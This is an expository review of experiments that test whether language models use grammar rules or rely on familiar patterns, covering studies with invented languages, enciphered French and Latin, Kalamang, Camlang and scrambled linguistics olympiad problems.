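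Lupyan and Yang also replaced every content word with the same word, BLANK. In the usual version, each nonsense word always stands for the same English word, so a model could in principle learn what *weash* means. BLANK makes this impossible, yet the average score did not fall. Words that occurred more often in a passage were somewhat easier to translate, but overall the model seems to have gained little from learning the new vocabulary. It relied more on the English that remained. The model did better on passages with a higher proportion of function words, and scores dropped when the researchers removed prepositions and auxiliary verbs, or punctuation, or capitals and numerals.

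Jabberwocky translation is therefore a poor test of learning a language. The nonsense text keeps English grammar but substitutes invented words, and the model only translates it into ordinary English. It never has to put a verb in an unfamiliar place or use a new word ending. The task tests whether a model can recover meaning from very general patterns, and models often can.

However, Lupyan and Yang found that only reasoning models could do this. Base models failed, and models that follow instructions without reasoning did badly. A base model might fail because it does not treat the prompt as a request, but that doesn't explain the poor results of the instruction-following models. Perhaps a reasoning model can write down a tentative meaning for one word and check it against the rest of the passage. If so, the pattern matching involves some trial and error. Lupyan and Yang say they have only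 a vague idea of the mechanism.

People can do a little of this too. In an earlier experiment that Lupyan and Yang describe, adults read a children's story of about 600 words in similar nonsense, and 38% then chose "an insect" as the meaning of *stronk*, which had replaced "cricket". None of the people who hadn't read the story chose it.

### Playing The Gostak

A model can check its guesses in a game, but not in a translation test. Carl Muckenhoupt's *The Gostak* (2001) is a text adventure, a game in which the player types commands and reads what happens. Its name comes from "The gostak distims the doshes", a sentence Andrew Ingraham made up to show how much grammar alone can convey. The game's language is English with most of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs replaced by invented words, according to IFWiki's *The Gostak*. The player has to work out enough of these to give commands.

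Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas had a model play *The Gostak* without human help. The game rejected "Inspect glauds" and "Look glauds". The model then tried *vorl*, a verb from the opening text, and got a useful response. After about ten minutes, they asked it to define 14 words. It correctly identified *dape* as a valid command. Some of its other definitions can be compared with the meanings that *50 Years of Text Games* gives or implies in its account of how people play the game.

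| Word | The model's definition | Players' reading |
|---|---|---|
| *reb* | Do or perform | See or look |
| *tunk* | Strike or engage | Examine |
| *gomb* | Engage or attempt | Enter (*degomb* is "exit") |
| *jirf*, *kirf* | Move or navigate | A pair of opposite directions |

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas say that the model began to converge on "roughly correct meanings", which overstates the accuracy of this list. The model got *tunk* wrong because the game had printed "A gitch tunks you from the hoggam". It took this as an attack and tried to retaliate, misspelling the verb. If *tunk* means "examine", the gitch was only looking at the player. Creatures in adventure games often attack the player, so the model seems to have filled the gap with what is common, as o3 did with MSG.

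The model may also have seen help with the game in training. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas warn that players have published word lists, and IFWiki links to one. A forum thread, *Let's Play*, reproduces the help menu and other text from the game. As a check, the researchers asked models without web access to define the words before playing, and the models failed completely. This check is useful but not conclusive, because the game's text might trigger recall that a question without that context does not. The model's mistakes are better evidence that it wasn't recalling a list, because a model that remembered a good one would be unlikely to define *reb* as "do".

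Definitions may be the wrong thing to grade. Muckenhoupt has said that some of the words don't correspond to anything that exists. One contributor to *Let's Play* advises against translating the directions, since a player only needs to know that they form two pairs of opposites. A better test would be whether a model that had gone *kirf* used *jirf* to get back.

### What critics still dispute

Cybernetic Forests' *Unreasonable Effectiveness*, a reply published the same week as the first paper, agrees that the translations are remarkable but denies that they involve thinking. It argues that a model is capable of "transforming text, not writing it", and that the meaning comes from the prompt, whose structure a person created. It also defends the phrase "stochastic parrot", arguing that critics focus on the parrot and ignore the word "stochastic".

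The reply is right about the structure, since a journalist wrote the sentence about Smith's 88 receptions and Gemini only had to fill in what was missing. But the prompt didn't state that *plonges* were receptions, so that knowledge had to come from the model's weights. The reply also gives no reason to expect different translations from those that Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas expect, so testing more nonsense passages could not settle the disagreement, which is about what counts as thinking.

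### Measuring how general a pattern is

Zimmerman and colleagues, who argue that models abstract, concede that everything in their paper counts as pattern matching if patterns can be as abstract as one likes. Used that broadly, the term explains very little. It is more useful to ask how general a model's patterns are, which an experimenter can measure by changing a detail that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the answer changes.

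*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* tests people and language models on everyday scenes. In one, a cup of coffee is on the table and somebody turns on the stove. When asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly said colder. When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1% did. Language models were also sensitive to such changes. Across the main set of questions, people averaged 71%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, partly because the models avoided mistakes that people often made.

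The researchers also examined attention heads, the components that carry information between words, in models whose weights are public. Some heads responded mainly to a relation, such as "north of", and others mainly to the objects, such as a painting or a mountain. Switching off the object heads reduced the similarity between the models' answers and people's more than switching off the relation heads did. A single model can therefore contain both specific and general patterns, and an experiment can show which matter more for a given kind of answer.

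In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define pattern matching more narrowly, as swapping fragments that have behaved identically. Suppose a learner has seen that ABX and CDX give the same result. If it has also seen the result of ABY, it can predict the result of CDY without having seen it. The researchers call the set of inputs a learner can reach through such swaps its coverage.

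They trained small GPT-2 models on codes of this kind. Inside coverage, the models did better when more shared examples supported a swap. One example was enough in principle but often not in practice. Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long the models trained. No learner could have done better, because the researchers had generated the codes at random and there was no wider rule to learn.

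An invented language can have a rule that covers sentences no word swap would produce, so an experimenter can test whether a model gets those sentences right. That would take more than pattern matching in the narrow sense, even if Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas would still call the rule a pattern.

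## Do models use the grammar they are given, or familiar words and worked examples?

The most direct way to test whether a model uses grammar rules is to put a grammar in the prompt and ask the model to translate. But almost every grammar also contains translated sentences. A grammar of the toy language would state that nouns add *-ne* in the plural, then give an example such as *vesha ralk mupne*, "The child sees the birds". If a model later writes *mupne*, it may have applied the rule or copied the word from the example.

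### One book on Kalamang

Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no written texts, but the linguist Eline Visser has published a dictionary and a 500-page grammar of it. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models the grammar, a word list and some translated sentences, and had them translate between Kalamang and English. The models did fairly well, though worse than a person who did not speak Kalamang and worked from the same materials.

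Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) asked which parts of the grammar had helped in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. A typical example in the book gives a Kalamang sentence, a piece-by-piece gloss and a translation. In one, *sor*, "fish", has the ending *-at*, which marks it as the thing the dog ate. The researchers put all the translated sentences and words in one file and the explanations, about four fifths of the text, in another. Gemini 1.5 Flash then translated 100 sentences with different parts of the material in its prompt. Scores again run from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with a reference translation.

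| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Translation into English was no better with the whole book than with only its examples. Translation into Kalamang was 3.6 points better with the whole book, but the book's explanations also contain Kalamang words that the examples lack. Aycock and colleagues found that the share of test words that appeared in a prompt predicted the score well, without assuming that the model had learned any grammar. The explanations alone did better than an empty prompt but no better than a word list. NLLB, a small translation model the researchers trained on the book's example sentences, scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book.

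This is good evidence that most of the benefit came from the examples, but the test was not very sensitive to grammar. A translation with the right words and a wrong ending still shares most of its letters with the reference, so correct vocabulary can raise the score much more than correct grammar. The book was also written for linguists, not learners. In a task that tested grammar more directly, Gemini had to choose between a real Kalamang sentence and a version with its words out of order. Adding a short summary of the language's grammatical features to the examples raised accuracy by up to 3 percentage points. The researchers concluded that they had no evidence of models using grammatical explanations to translate, which doesn't show that models can't.

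### Enciphered French and Latin

A better experiment would keep the words and examples the same and change only the explanations. It would also use a language that the model had never met, while the experimenters knew it well enough to mark every answer right or wrong. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, managed this by enciphering French and Latin. (Other researchers have scrambled the letters of olympiad puzzles for similar reasons.)

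Language models can often decode an ordinary letter-for-letter cipher, so the researchers replaced some letters with single letters and others with consonant-vowel pairs, using a new cipher for each of 1,400 test items. A plural ending still marks the plural under such a cipher, but it is no longer recognisable as French. They also made a "reversed French", spelled backwards, in which suffixes become prefixes and the word order is reversed.

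They then wrote short grammars, adapted from Wikipedia's pages on French and Latin, and tested GPT-4o mini with three kinds of prompt. The first contained only the dictionary entries needed for the translation. The second added the translated examples from the relevant part of the grammar. The third also included the explanations around those examples, so the model had that whole part of the grammar. Any improvement from the second prompt to the third must come from the explanations.

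The table gives the percentage of exactly correct translations from English when the model wrote out its reasoning. The French rows combine ordinary and reversed French.

| What the model had to translate | Dictionary | Dictionary and examples | Dictionary, examples and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns ("the corals") | 0 | 15 | 66 |
| Masculine plurals with adjectives ("the new games") | 0 | 2.5 | 31 |
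| Feminine plurals with adjectives ("the pretty houses") | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Verb forms ("we would choose") | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Verbs with plural objects ("she was admiring the corals") | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Latin sentences ("the horse fears the pirate") | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The rise from 15% to 66% in the first row is the clearest evidence of rule use in any of these experiments. Most French nouns add *-s* in the plural, but *corail*, "coral", becomes *coraux*, so the model had to find the right rule and apply it to letters it had never seen in that role.

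The model also did much worse when the French was more complex. The dictionary lists adjectives in the masculine singular, so "the new games" only needs the adjective made plural, while "the pretty houses" needs it made feminine as well. With this extra step, accuracy fell from 31% to 3%. On longer sentences, such as "the crosses that we chose", the model got nothing right even when it was given the rules.

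Knowledge of French can't explain the endings, because the cipher was new and the model had to get their spelling from the prompt. But enciphered French keeps the grammar of French, and the model may have recognised it in the explanations and relied on what it already knew. That could have helped with the order of nouns and adjectives, for instance.

Marmonier and colleagues then trained the same model on worked solutions in enciphered French. Every training item had its own cipher, and the training prompts used reworded versions of the grammar. With the rules in the prompt, the average score across the tasks rose from 9.5% to 62.9%, and the score for "the crosses that we chose" and similar phrases rose from 0% to 90%. When the researchers left the explanations out of the prompt but kept the examples, the trained model averaged 1.4%, so it still needed the rules.

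But the training did not improve translation with Latin, which the researchers had left out of the training data. The trained model still got at most 3% right when translating into enciphered Latin, and its average in the other direction fell from about 10% to about 1%. It had learned to apply French rules under any cipher, but it had not become better at following a grammar in general. This fits the sceptics' view that models do best with kinds of rules they have practised, though it doesn't support the stronger claim that they ignore the rules in the prompt.

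### Reading and writing an unknown language

Explanations helped GPT-4o mini translate in both directions, but it scored much higher translating into English. With the rules in the prompt, it averaged 32% into English and 9.5% into the enciphered languages. In *Rashid*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with a much stronger model, GPT-5.1, and harder texts. They enciphered ten languages, including German, Turkish, Hindi and Vietnamese, and asked for translations of whole paragraphs.

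The researchers added help to the prompt one step at a time: dictionary entries, three translated examples, the dictionary forms of inflected words, labels for case and tense, and finally a short description of the language's word order. Scores for translation into English generally rose as the prompt grew. For translation from English, the fullest prompt hardly beat a program that replaced each word with its dictionary equivalent, at least on the two measures based on more than matching letters.

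A person who knows what the words in a sentence mean can often guess how they fit together and translate the sentence into good English. The Jabberwocky translations rely on the same skill. Translating into the new language also requires producing its word endings and word order. Success at translating into English is therefore weak evidence of rule use, and success in the other direction is stronger evidence.

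Bafna and colleagues had another language model list the errors in each translation, using a scale on which one critical error earns the worst score. With all the help in the prompt, 88% of the translations into English and 99% of those into the new language got that score. The researchers also read samples themselves and found that the description of word order helped GPT-5.1 arrange simple phrases, but that grammatical information helped less as the text got longer.

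### Grammars without example sentences

Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, avoided the problem of examples by leaving them out. They gave models a grammar that defines two languages at once. One rule might put the verb before its object in the first language and after it in the second, while other rules pair words across the two languages. The researchers illustrate the method with English and Japanese, where such rules turn "I open the box" into *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*. In the experiments, a program made up all the words, and the prompt contained only the rules and a sentence to translate.

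GPT-5 was almost perfect on the shortest sentences and the smallest grammars. It had no translated sentence to copy and no meaning to guess from, so it must have used the rules. This directly answers the doubts raised by the Kalamang results. However, a list of formal rules is much easier to apply than a linguist's prose, and each word had exactly one equivalent, which is rare in real languages.

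Accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from a few dozen rules towards several thousand, and less sharply as sentences got longer. Each word and its translation count as a rule, so the large grammars are mostly vocabulary lists. GPT-5's most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word from the list, leaving a word untranslated and dropping a word. It seems to have had more trouble with keeping track of vocabulary than with grammar.

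The word order of the second language made almost no difference. GPT-5 did about as well with object-verb-subject order, which fewer than 1% of the world's languages use, as with English word order. If models merely reused common grammars, GPT-5 should have done worse with the rare order.

Unfamiliar scripts, by contrast, lowered accuracy considerably. With the same grammar, accuracy fell when the second language used Cyrillic letters and fell further with Hebrew ones. When the Hebrew letters carried vowel marks, GPT-5 got nothing right at any length or grammar size. The rules were no harder to follow, but the model could not reliably write down the result. Familiar material therefore matters even when the grammar is new, and researchers who don't control for script could mistake this problem for an inability to use rules.

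*RELIC*, by Petty, Hu and colleagues, also leaves out translation. A model reads a grammar and decides whether a string of symbols fits it. The test appeared in 2026 but used models from spring 2025. A tiny grammar might require an A followed by a B, where A is *t43 t51* and B is *t66 t72*. The string *t43 t51 t66 t72* fits that grammar, but *t51 t43 t66 t72* does not.

The researchers generated 200 grammars, with up to about 500 rules for combining symbols, and strings of up to 50 symbols. Random guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 70% overall, while GPT-4.1 scored 54%. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but accuracy fell steadily as the grammars grew. No model beat chance on grammars with close to 500 combining rules.

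GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions show their reasoning, so the researchers could see how the models reached their answers. Given a small grammar and the string *t30 t24 t24 t23 t4*, GPT-4.1 mini tried the possible places to split the string and found a combination of rules that produced it. On harder problems, the models often guessed instead. One correctly rejected a string, but its stated reason was that the string lacked a symbol that wasn't in the grammar.

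Petty and colleagues then had GPT-5 sort the answers into those that tried to work through the rules and those that guessed. They plotted the result against the length of the string, not the size of the grammar. The proportion of answers that worked through the rules peaked on short strings and then dropped quickly. The amount of reasoning also grew at first, peaked at roughly a tenth of the permitted length and then shrank, when it should have kept growing. The work that a standard method needs is proportional to

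*G* × *ℓ*³,

where *G* is the number of rules and *ℓ* is the length of the string. Doubling the string's length multiplies the work by eight. OpenAI hides most of the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their reasoning also got shorter on long strings, from which the researchers inferred that they had started guessing too.

A model that gives up on a long string may still be able to apply the rules to a short one. A person applying 500 rules to a string of 50 symbols by hand would probably start guessing too. The researchers also note that models may have learned how to solve this kind of problem from their training text, but the grammars were new, and applying a known method to new rules meets the definition of abstraction.

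### Learning from feedback

Children are taught little explicit grammar and learn a great deal from conversation, so it would be useful to know whether a model can learn a language from replies alone. In *Talking with Oompa Loompas*, Swain, Krishnatray and colleagues (2025) tested this with an invented language, Tinkatongue. A simple program opens with a sentence such as *banu tira lomo*. If the model answers with a valid sentence, the program replies *koro* and continues the conversation. Otherwise it replies *moko lira bani*.

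Each of the three models tested had to complete three conversations, and none completed even one within 100 turns. Claude 3.5 Haiku produced a valid sentence in 34% of its turns, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 6% and GPT-4o mini in 1%. Results were similar in a second language with the same design but different words.

Tinkatongue has almost no grammar to learn, so this failure is less striking than it looks. A sentence is valid only if it is on a fixed list of 100, and nothing about its form distinguishes it from invalid three-word sequences. The main prompt already told the models that every sentence has three words and that neighbouring sentences share a word. The published list uses 25 different words, which can form 15,625 three-word sequences, so at most one in 156 is valid. A learner can find the valid ones only by trying sequences or by copying.

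In the longest published transcript, Gemini kept rearranging *banu*, *tira*, *lomo* and a few other words. Of its 22 turns marked as valid, 19 repeated the program's most recent sentence. In one stretch, Gemini led the program through all four lines of a listed conversation just by copying.

Swain and colleagues compare this behaviour to babbling and imitation in children. They also report that every model recovered perfectly from negative feedback, but the recovery score is perfect even in sessions where a model never produced a valid sentence, so it can't measure recovery. Tinkatongue rewards memory and patient searching, but it provides no evidence about whether models can learn rules from feedback, because a model that looked for a rule would have found none.

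### Camlang

Camlang is closer to a complete human language than any of the languages above. Liu, Chen and colleagues built it for *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room* (2025) to test whether a model can use a grammar book and a dictionary as an adult learner does.

A Cambridge linguistics student led the design, with help from three other linguistics students at Cambridge and Oxford. They borrowed features from unrelated language families. They took vowel harmony from the Turkic languages, where the vowels of a word change to match one another, and consonant mutation from the Celtic languages, where a neighbouring word or particle changes a consonant. Each feature exists in some real language, but the designers know of no language that combines them all.

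Four students then independently translated the same 207 English sentences into Camlang over three rounds. Wherever their versions differed because a rule was missing or unclear, the team revised the grammar. The finished grammar book is short, at about 9,500 words and symbols, and includes examples in Camlang. The dictionary has 1,511 entries, of which only 42 are recognisable loanwords, such as *rajdiw* ("radio").

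Camlang agrees with English on 44% of the grammatical features that could be compared from a standard list, and with Turkish on 63%. Knowing Turkish might therefore help a model somewhat, but no well-known language closely matches Camlang.

#### One word in seven pieces

The word *lichéwcymyśür* means "when you are answering". More literally, it is something like "at your being in the middle of answering".

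| Piece | What it does | What happens to it in the word |
|---|---|---|
| *li* | "You" | Stays *li* |
| *x* | Links "you" to what follows | Merges with the next *c* to give *ch* |
| *cew* | "Answer" | Becomes *chéw* |
| *ce* | Repeats the start of *cew* to show an action in progress | Becomes *cy* |
| *ma* | Turns the verb into a noun | Becomes *my* |
| *s* | Marks the genitive, the case that "at" requires here | Merges with the next *j* to give *ś* |
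| *jur* | "At" | Becomes *śür* |

A learner who joined the pieces without applying the sound changes would get *lixcéwcemasjur*, which is not a word of Camlang. The sound changes also make reading hard. The dictionary lists *cew*, but the word on the page contains *chéw*, so the learner has to undo the changes before looking anything up.

#### The test and its scores

Liu and colleagues took 47 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions in English, and translated them into Camlang. One is about how a cat could get to another continent. Each question has six options, including "none of the above", so random guessing would get about eight right on average (17%).

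The models could either search the grammar and dictionary as files or read both in full in the prompt. The table shows each model's better Camlang score from these two setups. In the English test, the models had neither the grammar nor the dictionary.

| | Camlang | English |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistics student | 87% (41 of 47) | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 47% (22 of 47) | 96% |
| o3 | 47% (22 of 47) | 98% |
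| DeepSeek-R1 | 40% (19 of 47) | 85% |
| o4-mini | 26% (12 of 47) | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 21% (10 of 47) | 89% |

The paper's summary lists GPT-5's score in English as 98%, but its detailed results list that score for o3. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main finding that the models could answer the questions in English but mostly couldn't understand them in the invented language.

The scores are imprecise because there were only 47 questions. GPT-5's 22 right answers are well above chance, but its accuracy on a much larger set of such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 61%. GPT-4o's ten right answers are about what guessing would produce.

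The human score needs more caution because it comes from one person, a first-year linguistics student at Oxford. The student spent an average of 11 minutes on each question, almost nine hours in all, and could remember words and rules from one question to the next, while the models got each question in a separate prompt. The result shows that a trained and patient person can learn Camlang from the two books, but not how well people in general would do. The four students' translations became more alike over the three rounds, which is further evidence that the language can be learned, although these students also helped to write its rules.

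Part of the models' difficulty was looking words up. When o3 had to search the files, its score fell from 47% to 28%. Searching for a word as it appears in the text often finds nothing, because the dictionary lists only basic forms.

#### How the models reached their answers

Answering a Camlang question correctly does not require much grammar. One question asks, "A child wants to survive. What does he need to do?" The options are study, fall down, play, ask questions, eat, and none of these. A reader who finds only "live" and "need" in the dictionary can choose "eat" without knowing which word is the subject.

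GPT-4o chose *e ghöt* on even less evidence. Its search failed to find most of the words, so it picked *e ghöt* from the several options containing *ghöt* because that seemed "a simple and direct match".

Liu and colleagues therefore read the explanation for every correct answer. They checked whether each one showed a correct analysis of the question's grammar, an understanding of the question and an understanding of the options. On the strictest count, which required all three to be correct and complete, GPT-5 with both books in its prompt got none of the 47 questions, while the student got 26.

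That zero exaggerates the problem. For 20 of its 22 correct answers, GPT-5 interpreted the options correctly but did not fully explain them, which the strictest count treats as a failure. When the researchers accepted incomplete explanations of meaning but still required a correct and complete analysis of the grammar, GPT-5 got 9 and the student 28. When they also accepted incomplete analyses of grammar, GPT-5 got 14 and the student 32. GPT-5 analysed the question's grammar correctly, at least in part, in 15 of its 22 correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 5 of 19, and all ten of GPT-4o's explanations were entirely wrong.

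A written explanation may also omit or misrepresent how the model reached its answer. But a correct analysis of a Camlang question is hard to produce by accident, and the model could not have copied one from existing text. GPT-5's nine complete analyses are therefore better evidence of rule use than its overall score of 47%.

Liu and colleagues did not test the models with the dictionary alone, so nobody knows how many of its 22 right answers GPT-5 would have got without the grammar book. The book also contains sample sentences, so, as with Kalamang, the models may have relied on the examples rather than the grammar rules. Liu and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and the newest model they tested was GPT-5, released in August 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so its score is a poor guide to what a model could do with Camlang at the end of 2026.

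### Words first, rules second

Vocabulary is usually the most useful help a prompt can give, since nobody can translate a sentence without knowing its words. In the Kalamang test, a word list helped at least as much as the book's explanations, and dictionary entries also raised the scores of the models that Jeong and colleagues tested. Translated examples provide words, endings and word order together, in a form that a model can copy.

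Experiments nevertheless show that models partly use the rules they are given. GPT-4o mini went from 15% to 66% on enciphered plurals when only an explanation was added, and GPT-5 translated short sentences almost perfectly from grammars that contained no examples. Neither result fits the view that models only copy examples or match words. But both come from short sentences and few rules, and performance dropped quickly when a translation needed more steps or the grammar grew.

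The sceptics' best remaining argument is that the rules were of familiar kinds, even though the words were invented. French plurals and verbs that follow their objects are common in the training text. The failure on Latin after so much practice with French supports this argument. The near-perfect translations into object-verb-subject order are evidence against it, because very few languages use that order and GPT-5 had only the rules in the prompt to show that the invented language did.

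## Do scores hold when a problem's familiar surface is removed?

A model that solves a puzzle about Turkish may have worked out the rule from the examples, or it may be relying on Turkish it learned in training. To tell these apart, researchers write disguised versions, which keep a problem's logic but change its letters, names or conventions. The same reasoning from the examples works on both versions, while knowledge of Turkish helps only with the original.

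A drop in the score can have two sources:

original score − disguised score = benefit of familiarity + cost of the disguise.

A model's score can drop on a disguised problem because the model relied on the familiar surface, which is the effect experimenters want to measure. The score can also drop because the disguise makes the problem harder even for a solver who never relied on familiarity, for example by adding odd-looking words or an extra decoding step. Much of the dispute over these experiments is about how much of the drop comes from each cause.

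### A Turkish puzzle in disguise

The Turkish suffix for "without" has four forms, and the last vowel of the word determines which one to use. It is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, *-süz* after *ö* or *ü*, and *-sız* after *a* or the dotless *ı*. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LINGOLY-TOO*, use a puzzle about this suffix to explain how they scramble a language. A smaller puzzle of the same kind looks like this:

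| Meaning | Turkish | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| house, homeless | *ev*, *evsiz* | *od*, *odgul* |
| eye, eyeless | *göz*, *gözsüz* | *zel*, *zelgil* |
| road, roadless | *yol*, *yolsuz* | *kav*, *kavgıl* |
| bucket, without a bucket | *kova*, *kovasız* | *yadö*, *yadögül* |
| name, nameless | *ad*, ? | *ös*, ? |

*Yol* and *kova* have the same first vowel but take different suffixes, so the last vowel must determine the suffix. *Ad* has the same last vowel as *kova*, so it takes the same suffix and becomes *adsız*. In the scrambled version, comparing *kav* with *yadö* in the same way gives *ösgül*. A model that has learned Turkish can produce *adsız* without using the examples, but not *ösgül*.

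The scrambling replaces each letter consistently, so *k* always becomes *y* and *v* always becomes *d*. The vowels move in pairs: *e* and *i* become *o* and *u*, *o* and *u* become *a* and *ı*, and so on. Speakers form the two vowels of each pair with similar lip and tongue positions, which is why one requires the other in the suffix. Shuffling the vowels one at a time would destroy this relationship and make the full puzzle much harder or even impossible.

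### Eighty-two olympiad problems

Khouja and colleagues applied this method to 82 problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, writing a separate set of scrambling rules for almost every problem. They kept people's names and any borrowed words a solver might need to recognise, but removed the language's name and hints about where people speak it. Each problem has up to six scrambled versions, so the test contains 5,990 scrambled items and 1,005 original ones. An answer counts only if it is exactly right. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still led to the solutions.

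The best models scored about 59% on the original problems. GPT-5 scored highest on the scrambled versions, with 48%. It got 81% on the easiest of these and 31% on the hardest.

Reasoning raised scores substantially. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% on the scrambled problems when it reasoned before answering and 30% when it didn't. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 31% at its high reasoning setting and 13% at its low one, although at the low setting it returned nothing for about one prompt in six. These gains are hard to explain as better recall, since nobody had written the scrambled languages down before.

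The models were also inconsistent. When Khouja and colleagues counted only each question's worst result across its scrambled versions, GPT-5's score fell from 48% to 29%. A solver who had worked out the rule for one version should be able to do so for the others. But this measure heavily penalizes occasional slips. A model that got each version right nine times in ten, with errors occurring at random, would get all six versions right only 53% of the time.

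### Remembered answers or a known language

The original problems and their solutions are online, so a model may have memorised some answers. To test this, Khouja and colleagues obtained five problems from the 2025 contest before they appeared online.

| Model | Original | Scrambled | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| o3-mini, high setting | 10% | 8% | 20% |
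| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% | 44% |

All four models did worse on the scrambled versions, even though none could have memorised the answers. The two reasoning models lost a fifth of their scores, and the two general models lost about two fifths. Five problems are too few to establish that the two types of model differ, but enough to show that memorised answers can't be the whole explanation.

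Knowledge of the languages is a better explanation for the drop in scores on scrambled problems. Khouja and colleagues removed the examples from the prompts, which made the problems impossible to solve by reasoning. On questions that were hard to guess, GPT-4o got about 7% right in the original languages, compared with 1% in the scrambled ones. For instance, it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh without the Welsh examples that the problem normally provides.

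The drops also tended to be larger for widely spoken languages, at least among the harder problems. Averaged over the models, scores fell by 59 percentage points on a Japanese problem, 59 on a Finnish one and 57 on an Italian one. Some scrambled versions of problems in Navajo and Tadaksahak, a language of Mali, were slightly easier than the originals. The strange look of scrambled text is therefore probably not the main cause of the drops, since it should have affected Japanese and Navajo more equally.

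### Strange text and strange tokens

The program that divides a model's text into tokens gives common letter sequences their own tokens but may split a scrambled word into unhelpful pieces. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) describes this problem in a test of logical deduction. When the experimenters replaced relations such as "is a friend of" with random strings of four to eight letters, ChatGPT often received the strings as single letters and reasoned badly. It did better with short labels such as *r1*, which were just as meaningless.

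Khouja and colleagues tested the tokenisation explanation on one multilingual model, Aya 23. They broke the puzzle-language text into single letters, either by splitting the tokens or by putting a dash between letters.

| How Aya 23 read the text | Original | Scrambled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 8.7% | 5.0% | 3.7 points |
| Dashes between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0.6 points |
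| One token per letter | 5.3% | 3.5% | 1.8 points |

Reading letter by letter did not raise the scores on scrambled text, so the researchers concluded that tokenisation alone does not explain the drop. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. With dashes, the difference between original and scrambled text almost vanished because the score on the original text fell. Dashes may have made familiar words harder to recognise, which would be consistent with the model relying on knowledge of the language. But losing useful tokens would produce the same result. Aya 23 also got at most 9% right under any condition, and about 3% of its letter-by-letter responses were unusable, so the test is weak evidence about stronger models.

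### People also do worse

Khouja and colleagues tested 172 people to estimate how much harder scrambling makes the problems. All had a degree and spoke only English. Each person had up to 45 minutes for one of six easy problems, in either its original or its scrambled form. The average score was 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the scrambled versions.

Almost none of the participants could have known Warlpiri or Kabyle, so most of their 5.7-point drop must come from something other than familiarity with the language. The researchers suggest that the scrambled words looked harder and that people put in less effort, and people did spend slightly less time on them. The drop is only borderline statistically significant, partly because half of the participants scored no better than guessing.

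On the same six problems, the models' average fell from 45% to 37%, and the reasoning models lost 5.8 points, about as much as people did. An appendix gives a larger drop for models, from 27.8% to 15.0%, perhaps because it averages over a weaker set of models. As a share of the original score, people lost 26%, while the models lost 19% by the first figures and 46% by the appendix's.

The difficulty added by the disguise could therefore explain the whole drop for reasoning models on easy problems, but not the drop of almost 60 points on Japanese. These results suggest that familiarity inflates scores a great deal in well-known languages and much less in obscure ones, and that reasoning models can often solve problems without it.

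### New problems, graded by the olympiad's jury

The newest models that Khouja and colleagues tested date from 2025, and models have improved quickly since. After the 2025 International Linguistics Olympiad, yongzx (2025) tested GPT-5 Pro on that year's problems and concluded that it could not win gold (*Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*). A year later, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave models the 2026 problems before they were public, and members of the olympiad's jury marked the answers (*The IOL-AI Challenge*). Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the gold-medal threshold of 70 and high enough for fourth place among 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored at silver-medal level.

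No model could have memorised these solutions. But the languages were real and the researchers did not scramble them, so a model might still have learned something about Yup'ik or Iquito in training. The researchers checked for this in two ways.

In the first test, the prompts omitted each language's name and background. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 60.1 to 57.2 on an automatic score, and GPT 5.6 Sol from 55.8 to 50.2, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 39.4 to 46.8. None of these overall changes was statistically reliable, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a moderate effect. Yélî Dnye was the only language with a reliable drop, and its name reveals part of an answer. *Dnye* means "language", and one question required the solver to translate *nkéli dnye*, "English language".

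Second, they asked nine models to pick out real words of the problem languages from four options. GPT 5.6 Sol got 75% right and Claude Opus 4.8 only 52.5%, although Claude was much better at solving the problems. Models that identified more words tended to score somewhat higher on the problems, but this may only mean that stronger models are better at both tasks.

These results show that a model can reach gold-medal level on problems about languages with very little text online. A strict sceptic would have to attribute that success to practice with older olympiad problems, but even then the model would still have had to work out the rules of Komnzo. The drops in *LINGOLY-TOO* still count as evidence, because removing a language's name disguises a problem much less than changing its spelling does.

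The jury did see a difference between the models' answers and the best human ones. Contestants tended to cover a whole problem in one compact analysis, while models often explained each part separately and sometimes contradicted themselves. Gemini gave a wrong account of how Yélî Dnye forms its colour terms in several parts of a problem, then gave the standard account when asked directly. Sánchez and colleagues had asked for a separate explanation with each part, which encouraged this. Still, the contradictions resemble GPT-5's inconsistency across scrambled versions of the same puzzle.

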